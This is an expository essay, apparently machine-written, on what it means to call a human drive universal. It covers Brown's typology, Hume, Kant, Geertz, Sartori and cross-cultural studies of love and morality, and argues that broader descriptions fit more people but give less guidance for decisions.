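# Absolute, statistical and abstract universals in claims about human drives

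## What it means to call a drive universal

A human universal is a trait found in every society on record, or in so many that coincidence is a poor explanation. Anthropologists have looked for such traits since the nineteenth century, and their candidates include grammar, cooking, envy and various drives. People commonly say that all humans want to survive, feel for others or look for meaning in their lives, and some now use such claims in proposals for AI systems that would act on values everyone shares. But "universal" can mean at least three things in these claims, and a finding that refutes one may not refute the others.

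A claim that care for kin is universal can refer to a practice or to a goal. One such practice is adults looking after children. In *Human Universals*, the American anthropologist Donald Brown (2002) included childcare in a list of several hundred traits that all known peoples seem to share. Singing to babies is a narrower practice. A great many societies do it, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay do not, according to research by the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill (ASU News, *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal*, 2025). The claim can instead name only the goal, that people want their relatives to do well. This version covers families that live very differently. In many Asian cultures, as the course publisher Lumen Learning notes, young adults stay in a household of several generations until they marry, while elsewhere they may leave years earlier.

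Childcare is an absolute universal, a trait found in every society that historians or ethnographers have described. Singing to babies is a near universal, a trait with a few known or suspected exceptions. The wish that one's relatives do well is an abstract universal, a trait that all societies share only when it is described without specifying how people act on it.

### Drives, behaviour, values and rules

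A drive is a lasting disposition to pursue some kind of goal. Researchers can't observe a drive directly, so they infer it from what people do and report about themselves. This inference can go wrong because, as Brown (2004) explains in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, the mind pushes people toward a small number of goals, such as food and mates, which they can reach by a practically endless variety of means. An observer sees the means and has to infer the goal from them.

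A drive can be present without the matching behaviour. In Brown's example, people who fast together feel hunger and thirst like anyone else, but they put up with both for a time because they want each other's approval. Their behaviour reflects a local compromise between conflicting drives. The same act can also come from different drives. A man who feeds his dead brother's children may be fond of them, or he may fear what the neighbours would say if he didn't, and a visitor who only watches the meals cannot tell which.

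A value is something people endorse, and a moral rule is something they demand of each other. Brown's alphabetical list mixes drives, practices, values and rules. "Preference for own children and close kin" is a drive, childcare is a practice, "generosity admired" is a value and "murder proscribed" is a rule. The list therefore can't be read as an inventory of what humans want or of what they approve of. It includes rape and, directly below, the prohibition of rape, because both the behaviour and the rule against it occur everywhere. Drives and values can conflict in the same way. Brown glosses the preference for close kin as "nepotism", and the list also includes a concept of fairness, so an official who gives a job to a cousin acts on one universal and violates another.

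Incest illustrates the difference between a drive and a rule. Anthropologists spent decades studying the incest taboo, which is a rule. Researchers with an evolutionary outlook later turned to incest avoidance, a disposition also found in many animal species, which have no taboos.

People may also have a drive without any concept of it. Anthropologists call a feature emic if a people consciously represents it in its own culture, and etic if it is there whether or not anyone represents it. Grammar is an etic universal because every people has it, but not every people has the idea of grammar. Brown thinks emic universals are probably much rarer. Interviews about what people value will miss a drive that people have but never speak of.

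Of the three popular candidates, only empathy has its own entry on Brown's list. Survival has no entry under that name, though "fear of death" comes close. The nearest entries to the search for meaning include "world view", myths and belief in the supernatural. Someone who wants to call that search universal has to group these entries under one broader heading, and what the claim means depends on how broad that heading is.

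### Brown's five kinds of universal

In *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, a later look back at the book of that name, Brown recalls adapting the formal types of universal from linguistics, where the study of universals was already respectable. The 2004 version of the classification has five types.

Absolute universals are the simplest kind. Brown's examples include myths, tools, gossip, the family and empathy. Such claims are always made only so far as anyone has looked, because nobody can examine every society, and items do drop off the list. In 2004 Brown still wrote that all societies have music and dance, but Singh and Hill's work on the Northern Aché, who have lost dance and songs for infants, now counts against the claim about dance. Brown also came to doubt the list's entry for the Oedipus complex, Freud's theory that a child competes with one parent for the love of the other, after a critic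 objected to the model of the mind behind it.

Making fire and keeping dogs are examples of near universals. There are good reports of a very few peoples who used fire without knowing how to make it, and of a few who had no dogs.

A conditional universal is an if-then rule that holds everywhere, although its outcome varies with circumstances. Brown compares it to calluses, which not everyone has but which grow on skin under steady friction. A cultural example is that if a society prefers one hand for greetings or oaths, it prefers the right. The universal is the rule itself, so societies with no such preference are not exceptions. Brown suggests that standards of beauty may work similarly. On this account, people judge a face against the average of the faces they have seen, so the same mechanism will lead two populations with different faces to admire different ones.

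For Brown, a statistical universal is a trait that appears in unrelated societies much more often than expected by chance, even if most societies lack it. For example, in surprisingly many unrelated languages the word for the pupil of the eye also refers to a little person, probably because anyone who looks closely into another's eye sees a small reflection there. Brown admits that it is a stretch to call this a universal at all, but the term applies because the explanation rests on an experience open to everybody.

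The last kind is the universal pool, a limited set of options from which every society makes its selection. The international phonetic alphabet is a rough example, since each language uses some of a finite stock of speech sounds. Similarly, a small set of contrasts, such as sex (brother and sister) and generation (father and son), accounts for the differences between kinship vocabularies in nearly all societies. No single option in a pool has to be universal. A claim that all human motives come from a fixed set would be of this kind, and it could be true even if two societies drew quite different motives from that set.

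### The several uses of "statistical universal"

Other writers use the fourth term, "statistical universal", differently from Brown. Singh (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Universals*, defines it as a trait whose frequency exceeds a threshold set in advance. Verhoef and Ravignani (2021), in *Melodic Universals Emerge or Are Sustained Through Cultural Evolution*, require a feature to be both very frequent and more frequent than chance predicts. Music researchers use the term mainly to distinguish such features from absolute universals. According to *A computational study on outliers in world music*, Patrick Savage and colleagues compared 304 recordings from around the world and found no property without exceptions, only properties that are statistically consistent across regions. Brown reports that the German anthropologist Christoph Antweiler drops the qualifier and calls a trait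 a universal if it occurs in unrelated peoples more often than chance predicts.

The same data can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose that newlyweds must live with either the bride's family or the groom's, and that chance alone would split societies evenly. In a sample of 200 unrelated societies, newlyweds live with the groom's family in 120. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5), so 120 is nearly three standard deviations higher. The custom meets a definition that requires only a frequency well above chance, even though 80 societies do the opposite, but it fails one that requires 90 per cent of societies, or 180.

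Drives raise a further problem for the chance test. We can estimate how often two languages would share a metaphor by accident. It is much harder to estimate what share of societies would care for their kin "by chance", and without that figure we can't tell whether the observed share exceeds it. A stated threshold avoids this problem, though someone has to choose the number. From here on, a statistical universal is a trait that occurs in unrelated societies well above chance, or above a stated threshold, but not in all of them. Near universals are the strongest case.

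### How widespread and how abstract

"Absolute" and "statistical" describe how many societies have a trait, while "abstract" describes how much detail the trait's description leaves out. These are separate scales, and describing care for kin differently changes its place on both scales.

| Description | What it specifies | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults live with several generations of family until they marry | A living arrangement | Common in many Asian cultures |
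| Adults sing to infants | A particular act | Near universal |
| Women do more of the direct childcare than men | Who does the work | Absolute universal on Brown's list |
| Adults look after children | An activity, by any method | Absolute universal on Brown's list |
| People want their relatives to do well | A goal only | Universal if one leaves out how people pursue it |

The same drive is a statistical universal if we describe it as singing to infants, but an absolute universal if we describe it as looking after children. Two people who disagree about whether care for kin is universal may therefore agree on every fact and differ only in how specifically they describe it.

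A fairly specific description can still fit every society, as the row on women's share of childcare shows. An abstract description doesn't automatically fit everyone. Psychologists have long summarised personality in five broad dimensions, the "Big Five", which are about as general as descriptions of character get. Yet Singh points out that among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, traits cluster along two dimensions. Making a description more abstract helps it fit more societies, but researchers still have to check whether it fits them all.

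An abstract universal is a trait that all societies share *only* when it is described in general terms, and that differs between them when it is described in detail. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn gave an extreme example. Zuni culture prizes restraint and Kwakiutl culture encourages people to show off, but Kluckhohn held that both peoples share one universal value, which is prizing the distinctive norms of one's own culture. Geertz, in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, called this an evasion and objected that such universals are empty categories. Kluckhohn's claim may well be true of every society, but it is so general that restraint and display both satisfy it.

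A conditional universal, such as the rule about preferred hands, accounts for variation by specifying what will happen if a certain condition holds, so it keeps its detail and can turn out false. If the Zuni and the Kwakiutl differed because of some known difference in their circumstances, a conditional rule would include that difference, whereas Kluckhohn's formula includes no such condition.

### Societies, individuals and innate capacities

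A trait can be present in every society without being present in every person. Brown separates universals that describe a society as a whole from those that describe individuals. Every society has music, for example, though plenty of people never make any, whereas everyone past infancy uses gestures. Some individual universals hold only for one sex or one age group. Children everywhere, for instance, learn language with a skill that adults lack. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan drew a similar line in *Weird People* (2009), where they set aside claims about how whole societies behave and examined psychological traits that researchers had assumed all people have.

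Drives belong to individuals, so the fact that every society cares for its children does not show that every adult wants to. It does not even show that most adults want to strongly, because a weak tendency can produce a widespread custom if enough people pass it on. Verhoef and Ravignani studied how this might happen in music, using an experiment in which each participant memorised twelve slide-whistle sounds and then reproduced them for the next person to learn, in four chains of ten people. Over the generations, the sliding sounds tended to settle into more distinct pitches, and the chains showed some evidence of most of the seven melodic features the researchers were looking for, all of them common in music around the world. They take this as a sign that small biases in learning add up. However, the participants were university students in Amsterdam and San Diego who had heard music with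 those features all their lives, so the chains may have drifted toward music the students already knew.

Brown also distinguishes between manifest and innate universals. A manifest universal is one that observers can see or people readily describe. An innate universal is part of the evolved human mind and may take experiments to find, as the edge-detecting cells in the visual system did. A universal can be both, as smiling seems to be. Cooking is also a manifest universal, but Brown attributes this to the earliest humans, who already cooked and took the habit with them wherever they went. A practice can therefore be universal because it is old and useful, with no special drive behind it.

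The Northern Aché seem to have lost the practice of singing to infants, along with other complex customs, after their population shrank sharply. ASU News explains that singing to infants is more like making fire than like smiling, because somebody has to invent it and others have to learn it. Singh adds that people may still have evolved adaptations for responding to lullabies, and in the encyclopedia entry treats the psychological mechanisms as apparently universal and the practice as nearly universal. That is plausible, but the loss of a custom does not by itself show that the capacity for it is intact.

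When someone calls a drive universal, we can ask how they describe the drive, how many societies have it, and whether all members of those societies do. Even good answers may not help someone much in making a decision. Suppose a woman's father falls ill in a village eight hours from the city where she works. She could give up her job and move back, bring him to the city, pay a neighbour to look in on him, or leave the matter to her brother. All four are instantiations of care for kin, meaning concrete acts that people somewhere would take as examples of it. "People want their relatives to do well" is true of her and of everyone she might ask for advice, but it rules out none of these options. A description gives behavioural guidance to the extent that it narrows what someone following it can do. How much guidance can a description still give once it is broad enough to fit everyone?

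## Why a broader description covers more people and says less

"Adults sing to infants" leaves out the Northern Aché. Broadening the description to "adults look after children" includes them, but it also covers acts other than singing. A father fits the broader description if he feeds his daughter, carries her or keeps her away from the fire, even if he never sings to her.

Suppose description B follows from description A, so that whoever fits A also fits B. B's coverage, meaning the share of societies or people that it fits, is then at least as large as A's. Every act that satisfies A also satisfies B, so B permits at least as many acts. Coverage may stay the same, however. Broadening "women do more of the direct childcare than men" to "adults look after children" loses detail without increasing coverage, since Brown lists both as universal.

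We can put a number on what a description tells someone who has to choose:

guidance = log₂(options available ÷ options left)

"Options available" counts the acts open to a person before she consults the description, and "options left" counts those that satisfy it. Guidance is measured in bits, and each bit halves the options. A description that leaves one option out of eight gives 3 bits, because eight halved three times is one. A description that excludes nothing gives log₂(1), or 0 bits. If description B follows from description A, B cannot give more guidance than A.

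### Three meanings of "survival"

Survival, a drive on which some writers would base the values of AI systems, shows how fast the number can fall. In this invented case, a woman is dying of lung disease and is too confused to decide anything for herself. Her children have to choose among eight courses:

1. Doctors keep her alive for as long as they can, with a ventilator, a feeding tube and repeated resuscitation.
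2. Doctors use the ventilator for two weeks and withdraw it if she is no better.
3. She stays in hospital, where doctors treat her infections but do not use a ventilator.
4. She goes home, and a visiting nurse gives her oxygen and antibiotics.
5. Doctors stop treating the disease and cut back the drugs that cloud her mind, so that she has a few clear days.
6. She has only pain relief, at home, and all her relatives come to stay.
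7. She has only pain relief, and the money saved pays for her grandchildren's schooling.
8. She has only pain relief, and the money saved pays to print the book she wrote.

If survival means prolonging bodily life by every means, only course 1 remains. If it means avoiding death unless another motive outweighs it, the remaining courses depend on which motives count. If the children count only her pain and her dread of machines, and think these could justify withholding some treatments but not all, courses 1 to 4 remain. If survival means preserving her body, mind, family or legacy, all eight courses remain, since each of the last four preserves something on that list.

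| What "survival" means | Courses left | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonging bodily life by every means | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
| Avoiding death unless another motive outweighs it | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| Preserving body, mind, family or legacy | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |

A broader description covers more people. Many people refuse ventilators for themselves or their parents, so the strictest meaning excludes them, but it is hard to think of anyone who wants to preserve nothing on the longest list.

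The 1 bit in the middle row depends largely on the children's own assumptions, because "unless another motive outweighs it" does not specify which motives count or how much. If the children may also count the grandchildren's schooling and the book, all eight courses become possible again and the guidance drops to 0 bits. The phrase fits nearly everyone because each family can fill in its own weights.

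These numbers also depend on how we divide up the options. If two hospitals had a ventilator, we could list course 1 twice, and the strictest meaning would then leave two of nine options and score about 2.2 bits. A description that excludes none of the options scores 0 however we divide them, but that can change if we add a new one. If we added a ninth course, in which the children leave their mother alone and spend her savings on a holiday, even the broadest meaning would exclude it, leaving eight of nine options and scoring about 0.17 bits. The broadest meaning would still not help the children choose among the original eight.

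Broadening a true description of what someone wants keeps it true, but the broader description may permit things that the person would never accept. A daughter who wants her mother's heart to keep beating does want to preserve "body, mind, family or legacy", because she wants to preserve the body. But if the doctors took that description as their instruction, they could let her mother die, preserve her legacy in a book, and still claim to have followed it.

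### Hume's rivers

The puzzle is much older than the study of universals. In *A Dialogue* (1751), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, a traveller called Palamedes describes a distant country whose people most admire a man who married his sister, killed his child, helped to murder a friend who had saved his life, and finally hanged himself. Palamedes then reveals that he has been talking about the ancients, above all the Athenians, and that the murdered friend is Julius Caesar. The narrator responds with a similar description of the French, who in his telling take pride in seducing their friends' wives and kill each other over a joke. Palamedes concludes that custom and law are the chief foundation of moral judgement.

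The narrator disagrees. He points out that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, yet both rise in the same mountains and are pulled by the same gravity. Only the slope of the ground differs. He explains infanticide the same way. An Athenian father asked why he killed his newborn would say that he loved it and thought the poverty it would inherit a greater evil than death.

Love for one's children therefore describes both the Athenian father and every parent he would horrify. If the options are to raise the child or to let it die, knowing that a parent loves the child does not rule out either one, so it gives 0 bits of information about the choice. The one bit needed to tell which option the father chooses comes from his belief about poverty.

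Hume thought the shared principles had content. His narrator holds that people have only ever praised a quality because it was useful or agreeable, either to the person who had it or to others, and he uses this to explain why their judgments differ. In times of war, people admire military virtues more than peaceful ones. A degree of luxury that would ruin a Swiss person encourages industry in France or England, so the narrator expects different laws in Berne and London. Similarly, gravity determines a river's course only in combination with the slope of the land, but it prevents any river from running uphill.

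The narrator adds that better reasoning and more experience can correct a people's mistakes, and that the ancients would have changed their minds about assassination if anyone had been able to show them how much harm it does. This is convincing for assassination, where the argument is about consequences, but less so for the exposed infant, because experience does not plainly settle whether a poor life is worse than none.

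Some cases do not fit the scheme. The Romans mixed freely with women and despised dancing, whereas the Greeks, who hardly saw a woman outside their own homes, danced all the time. The narrator attributes this to chance. Palamedes then raises two more cases. The Greek philosopher Diogenes wanted to depend on nobody and indulged himself in public, while the French thinker Blaise Pascal cultivated a sense of his own dependence and denied himself innocent pleasures even in private. Both men had many admirers. The narrator replies that an experiment which succeeds in air may fail in a vacuum, and that no one can predict what will please people who have left ordinary life behind. This reply saves his principle by applying it to fewer people, and it lets him decide whose lives count as ordinary.

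### Kant on wanting to be happy

In Hume's scheme, two parents can share a principle but disagree about the facts. Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that the difficulty arises even within a single person. He held that we can safely presuppose one aim, happiness, in every human being, but that nobody can say definitely and consistently what he wants when he wants to be happy.

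He argued that a rational person who wants an end also wants the indispensable means to it that are in his power. A definite end therefore gives definite instructions. Someone who wants to divide a line exactly in two must draw arcs from its endpoints, and a poisoner can work from rules as exact as a physician's. Happiness would give equally strict instructions if we had a definite concept of it. But the idea of happiness is that of the greatest possible well-being, now and in every future condition, and we know only from experience what we might include in it. Riches may bring a man envy and worry. Knowledge may only show him more clearly the evils he can't avoid. A long life might turn out to be a long misery, and poor health has often kept people from excesses that good health would have allowed. A person would have to know everything to know what would make him truly happy.

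Kant regards recommendations to eat sensibly and be thrifty, polite and restrained as advice rather than commands of reason, because experience shows that these habits promote well-being only on average.

Advice of this sort excludes no option, so the formula above scores it at 0, which seems unfair. A finer measure is how much a description reduces our uncertainty about what someone who follows it will do. If eight options are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If advice then makes four of them three times as likely as the other four, the uncertainty falls to about 2.81 bits, so the advice is worth about 0.19 bits. The two measures agree when a description only rules options out and leaves the rest equally likely. The wish to be happy, combined with what people have learned about thrift and diet, therefore guides conduct a little, but all of that guidance comes from the lessons about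 thrift and diet, since the wish alone would leave the eight options equally likely.

### Geertz's three conditions

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz raised the same worry about his own profession. Several of his colleagues were looking for what all peoples have in common, believing this would reveal the core of human nature. Geertz set three conditions for the project and thought it failed all of them. The universals must be substantive, not empty categories. Researchers must trace them to particular biological, psychological or social processes. And they must be so central to being human that the differences between cultures look secondary by comparison.

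Geertz used religion to argue that universals lack substance. If "religion" means a people's most fundamental orientation to reality, it covers both the Aztecs, who tore the hearts from living victims, and the Zuni, who danced for rain, but the definition leaves that orientation unspecified. Belief in an afterlife has the same problem, because a version that fits Confucians, Calvinists and Zen Buddhists has to be so general that it has almost no content. Geertz called this a logical conflict, because calling religion universal means claiming that it has the same content everywhere, which it plainly does not.

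That puts it too strongly, because two religions can share some of their content without sharing all of it. The trade-off between coverage and guidance limits how much a universal description can tell us, but logic alone does not show that it must tell us nothing. Geertz grants that people everywhere mate and have children, have some sense of mine and thine, and shelter from the rain and sun. He calls such facts neither false nor unimportant, but of little use for drawing a true portrait of humanity. Researchers have to find out case by case how much a particular universal leaves open.

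His second condition is harder to dismiss. It is easy to match an institution to a need, such as marriage to reproduction, but almost any institution serves several needs, and Geertz saw no precise and testable way to state how institutions and needs were connected. The same problem arises with drives. Someone who files pilgrimage, stamp collecting and revenge under "the search for meaning" has not shown that one process underlies all three, and they may have only the label in common.

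The third condition matters less for guidance. Geertz observes that sickle-cell anaemia is far from universal, yet we still learn about human genetics from it, so we might likewise learn more about people from a rare custom than from a common one. His point is about understanding humanity, but a trivial trait that everybody shares could settle a practical question that a profound one would leave open.

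Geertz also argued that humans inherit only very general capacities, and that culture supplies the plans, recipes and rules that turn these into conduct. He remarks that we all begin with the equipment for a thousand kinds of life and end up having lived one. If his figure is taken literally, choosing one life from a thousand requires about 10 bits of information, which must come from something other than the equipment. The dying woman's children get their guidance from the hospital's routines, perhaps their religion's rules for the dying, and an aunt who insists that the eldest son decides, rather than by deducing a course of treatment from "survival".

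His evidence came from human origins. Some early hominids made simple tools when their brains were a third to half the size of ours, so most of the brain's growth took place after culture had at least begun. He inferred that the human brain can't direct behaviour without culture. The overlap makes it plausible that we depend heavily on culture, but it doesn't show how much our drives would direct behaviour without it.

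### Few goals and many means

Brown's distinction between a few goals and their many means offers a reply, because it leads us to expect different customs from a shared nature. Some customs may not serve the goal that shaped the mechanism behind them. The outer ear evolved to gather sound, but people also use it to hold up their glasses. Similarly, Brown cites the anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld's proposal that humans have a mental mechanism for sorting people into kinds, such as kin and occupations. It evolved when hardly anyone travelled far enough to meet people of another race, but racial thinking now draws on it. Brown concludes that the variation we observe is entirely compatible with all human minds sharing one design.

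This answers anyone who infers different drives from different customs. But if almost any custom could be a means to a shared goal, a custom's compatibility with that goal is poor evidence that people have it, and researchers need some independent sign. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the goal offers little guidance, since a person who knows only her goal still has all those means to choose from.

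A goal gives more guidance when it excludes a larger share of the options, even if infinitely many remain. There are infinitely many possible meals, but the goal of finding food still gives clear guidance to a hungry traveller who has a loaf, some sand and some nails. His body determines what counts as food, whatever his culture thinks of the loaf. The goal of preserving a legacy gives less guidance because nothing comparable determines what counts as preserving one.

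Conflict between drives is the harder problem for Brown. A complete list of human drives would include both the hunger and the wish for approval that his fasting companions feel, but not how much of one people will give up for the other, which may vary from place to place. The dying woman's children want her to live and want her not to suffer, and telling them that everyone has both wishes does not help them decide about the ventilator.

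### Marriage and the search for a middle level

Because a description can be too narrow to cover everyone or too broad to be informative, Norenzayan and Heine, who co-wrote *Weird People*, proposed that researchers look for universals at an intermediate level of abstraction. They used marriage as an example, but the idea appeals in other areas too. Psychologists who ask whether everyone needs to think well of themselves, for instance, have to decide how much the word "well" should cover.

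Lecture notes from MIT list five things that marriage does in most societies: it changes the status of a man and a woman, regulates sexual access between them, makes the wife's children legitimate, creates ties between the two families, and sets out economic duties. This description is detailed, but it is a claim about most societies rather than all of them.

The Nayars of Kerala, in southern India, were a well-known difficulty. Mencher, in *Kathleen Gough and Research in Kerala*, explains that Nayar men in central Kerala traditionally stayed in their mothers' lineage homes and visited their wives only at night, so husband, wife and children never formed a household. Parkin, in *Fragility of marriage*, describes other people who live in two places. In their villages, all the men go to their wives in the evening and return in the morning to their sisters, with whom they may work and have their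 main economic interests.

In 1959 the anthropologist Kathleen Gough, who had studied the Nayars, tried to define marriage in a way that would fit them and every other society. According to Mencher, Gough defined it as a relationship between a woman and one or more other persons that secures full birth-status rights for a child born to her, provided that the birth breaks none of the relationship's rules. Of the five functions in the MIT notes, this definition requires only the legitimacy of children. Critics have since pointed to societies that seem not to fit even definitions based on legitimacy.

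Gough's definition excludes friendships, business partnerships and love affairs that give a child no standing. A Nayar family that knows the local rules can use it to work out whether a daughter's baby has full rights by birth, but it doesn't help a couple decide where to live or who should pay for the food. How much detail a description needs to be useful therefore depends on the decision.

### Is the middle level a criterion?

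In 1970, the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori came closest to giving a rule for how abstract to make a concept. He was concerned with political concepts used to compare countries. "Civil service" is useless for a society that has no formal state, "administration" applies to more societies, and "staff" fits almost any political arrangement. Removing attributes from a concept moves it up this ladder of abstraction, so that it applies to more things. Done properly, this loses only detail, because the remaining attributes are as precise as before.

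Scholars often applied a concept to new cases without openly removing any attribute, and let its meaning blur instead. He called this conceptual stretching. The broadest meaning of "survival" looks like a case of this, because nobody says that bodily life is no longer part of the concept. The word still carries the urgency it has when someone is drowning, even when it is applied to printing a book.

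For Sartori, a concept has become too abstract when it no longer excludes anything. If we can't say what it is not, it applies to everything by definition, and no observation could count against it. He calls such concepts pseudo-universals. His example is "group" in a school of political theory that explained politics by the activity of groups but never said what a non-group would be. The theory still inspired workable empirical research because researchers relied, without saying so, on their own more concrete ideas of a group. The same shift in meaning is easy to make in arguments from universal drives. A speaker gets everyone to agree that people are driven by "survival" in a sense that includes legacy, then recommends a policy that follows only if survival means staying alive.

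The test rules out empty descriptions, but a weak description can pass it. "Preserving body, mind, family or legacy" excludes the holiday, so it is not a pseudo-universal, and it still leaves the children with eight courses. Sartori also doesn't supply a boundary for the middle of the ladder. He says that no hard and fast line separates the levels, and that the number of levels depends on how fine an analysis one needs.

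As it stands, "find an intermediate level" is closer to a wish than to a criterion. There is nearly always some description between a narrow one and a broad one, but it may not fit enough people or exclude enough acts. To make this a criterion, one could fix the decision, list the options, state how many people the description has to fit, and then choose the description that gives the most guidance among those that fit that many. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the three meanings of "survival" fit 20, 95 and 100 people in every hundred. If the description has to fit all hundred, it gives 0 bits of guidance, but if 95 is enough, it gives 1 bit, so long as those 95 also weigh their motives as the woman's children do. The criterion now gives a definite answer, even when the answer is that no useful description exists, as happens here if all hundred must fit. It also shows how many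 people the chosen description does not fit, in this case five, who may object to anyone acting as if it did.

### How an if-then rule keeps its detail

Unlike the descriptions compared so far, which name one goal or practice for everybody, a conditional universal can name different ones for different situations. Suppose families everywhere chose course 1 or 2 if doctors thought treatment could give the patient another good year, and course 5 or 6 otherwise. An observer who saw a ventilator in one house and a crowd of cousins in the next might conclude that the two families valued different things. Yet the same rule fits both families, and in either situation it narrows eight courses to two, which is 2 bits of information.

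Without its conditions, the rule reduces to the summary that families choose course 1, 2, 5 or 6. This summary also fits everyone, but it leaves four courses possible and so gives only 1 bit of information. The rule gives one more bit and still fits everyone, because it uses a fact about the patient that the summary leaves out. This is consistent with the logic at the start, since the summary follows from the rule and so must fit at least as many people. But that logic doesn't show that whatever is true of everyone must be vague, as people tend to conclude.

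Hume's remarks on war and luxury already have this form, and so does Brown's account of beauty, in which people everywhere judge faces against the local average. Geertz wanted anthropologists to look for "systematic relationships among diverse phenomena" rather than identical features in similar ones, and a rule that links circumstances to customs is one such relationship. If researchers can also identify the process behind the rule, it could meet the first two of his conditions, although he had little hope that any universal would meet even one.

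Field research has to establish whether people actually follow rules like this, and the researcher must be able to tell which condition holds without first looking at the outcome. One could rewrite Kluckhohn's formula as a conditional, so that if a culture prizes restraint, its members prize restraint, and if it encourages display, they prize display. But each "if" clause already contains the outcome, so we would learn nothing about why the Zuni and the Kwakiutl differ.

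A rule can also be precise and true of everyone and still be bad advice. Suppose parents everywhere gave less food to a sickly child when the harvest failed. An aid worker could use that rule to decide which children to look for first, but she would not advise parents to follow it.

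## Ethnographic records of drives in every society or nearly all

Brown's list of universals does not show how many societies were checked for each item. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) makes this criticism of the moral claims in his 1991 book and treats them as hypotheses that still need evidence. Many of the peoples anthropologists described no longer live as they did then, so researchers test most such claims against written records. They choose a sample of societies, collect what fieldworkers wrote about each one, and look for the trait in those accounts.

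### Turning ethnographies into data

An ethnography is a written description of a people, usually by someone who has lived with them. The Human Relations Area Files, or HRAF, is an archive of thousands of ethnographies from hundreds of societies. Professional indexers have labelled its paragraphs by subject, so a researcher can find everything filed under "ethics" for the Hopi or the Kurds. Reading the whole archive would take years, so many researchers use its Probability Sample of 60 societies instead. The sample's designers divided the world into 60 culture areas and picked one society at random from the well-documented ones in each (Syme, Garfield and Hagen, 2015, *Testing the bargaining vs. inclusive fitness models of suicidal behavior*). A society qualified only if the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on it and a trained ethnographer who could work in the local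 language had stayed for more than a year.

The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample has 186 societies. For each society, researchers have entered a single value for each of many variables, such as how people trace descent or where couples live after the wedding. About 50 societies appear in both samples, so a finding from one sample is not a fully independent check on a finding from the other.

Someone then has to turn prose into data. Curry and his co-author Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs from the 60 societies and marked whether people judged any of seven kinds of behaviour to be morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that they considered relevant. Researchers usually measure the agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa:

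kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if coders agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. For respect for property, kappa was a good 0.75. For fairness, it was only 0.14, although the two sets of codes matched on 1,241 of the 1,426 paragraphs, or 87 per cent. Both sides had marked most paragraphs as having nothing to do with fairness, and coders who applied the codes at random in the same proportions would match about 85 per cent of the time.

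The coders disagreed about how broadly to define fairness. The outside coder counted sharing of any kind, whereas the authors counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a quarrel. After discussion, all three agreed to keep the narrow meaning. They found evidence in only 9 of the 60 societies (15 per cent) that people value fairness, although the ethnographers had recorded ample praise for sharing. That figure depends at least as much on the authors' definition as on the societies.

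### Romantic love and the meaning of silence

Scholars long regarded romantic love as a European invention. The historian Lawrence Stone accepted that it might have arisen elsewhere, but only among elites with the leisure to cultivate their feelings. The anthropologists Jankowiak and Fischer tested these views against the 186-society sample in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love* (1992). They defined romantic love as an intense attraction in which someone idealises another person in an erotic context and expects the feeling to last for some time.

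They looked for five signs of passionate love in the first two years of a relationship: anguish and longing, songs or folklore about why people fall for each other, elopement out of mutual affection, local people's testimony that such love exists, and the ethnographer's own statement that it does. Any one sign was enough. They tried to exclude plain lust, and they did not count elopements that an ethnographer reported without explaining. They dropped 20 societies, mainly because the sources were poor or never discussed courtship, marriage or family life. They found passionate love in 147 of the remaining 166, or 88.5 per cent.

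In 18 of the other 19 societies, the ethnographers mention sexual affairs but not people's reasons for having them. Only Allan Holmberg, who studied the Siriono of Bolivia, distinguished love from lust and then denied that love was present. Jankowiak and Fischer nevertheless coded all 19 as "love absent", but dropped societies whose ethnographers had written nothing about courtship. If we drop the 18 as well, love appears in 147 of 148 societies, or 99.3 per cent. If we instead count every society without a positive finding as lacking love, the figure is 147 of 186, or 79 per cent. Brown suggested 95 per cent as a convenient threshold for a near universal, so whether love reaches it depends on how we count the societies where ethnographers didn't report whether love was present.

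The ethnographers may be responsible for much of that silence. Jankowiak and Fischer could find folklore, their best source of evidence, for only 4 of the 26 African societies, and for none of the 7 in which they found no love. *Love and Structure* describes another cause. In 1936 the American anthropologist Ralph Linton suggested that people capable of Hollywood-style love were about as common as people who could throw a genuine epileptic fit, and that with some encouragement anyone could imitate either. Anthropologists generally accepted this view, which gave them little reason to ask about love in the field.

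But the coding rules also make a finding of love more likely. In two cases Jankowiak and Fischer coded love as present although the ethnographer denied it, because the same ethnographer had recorded a tale or incident of passionate involvement. They describe no rule for overruling an ethnographer who affirmed love on weak grounds. The signs they accept as evidence are also broader than their definition of love. A couple may elope out of mutual affection without idealising each other, so the 147 societies may share something broader than love as they define it.

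Critics have also denied that love arises everywhere. The lecture notes *愛情與文化* ("Love and Culture"; 孫, 2012) attribute to the anthropologist Charles Lindholm the view that love appears only in small-scale societies that encourage people to move about socially and make their own decisions. Stone had expected nearly the opposite, that love needs a stratified society with a leisured class and a rich literature. Either view would make love a conditional universal. The 147 positive cases count heavily against both views, but only if the signs identify love as the critics understand it.

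Even if every society has romantic love, people act on it in very different ways. Nisa, a !Kung woman of the Kalahari, told her biographer that a husband offers warmth and security and a lover offers excitement, and she saw a place for both. In a tale popular in Song-dynasty China, Chang Po falls in love with a woman engaged to someone else, neglects his work, and elopes with her. Love also does not settle whom people marry. De Munck, Korotayev and Ustyuzhanin (2023), in *Love, Marriage, Family Organization and the Puzzle of Neolocality in Non-Industrial Societies*, revisit a long debate about which family arrangements make love a basis for marriage. Earlier researchers had found, surprisingly, that couples who live with or near relatives are more likely to marry for love than couples who set up house on their own.

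### Seven cooperative morals

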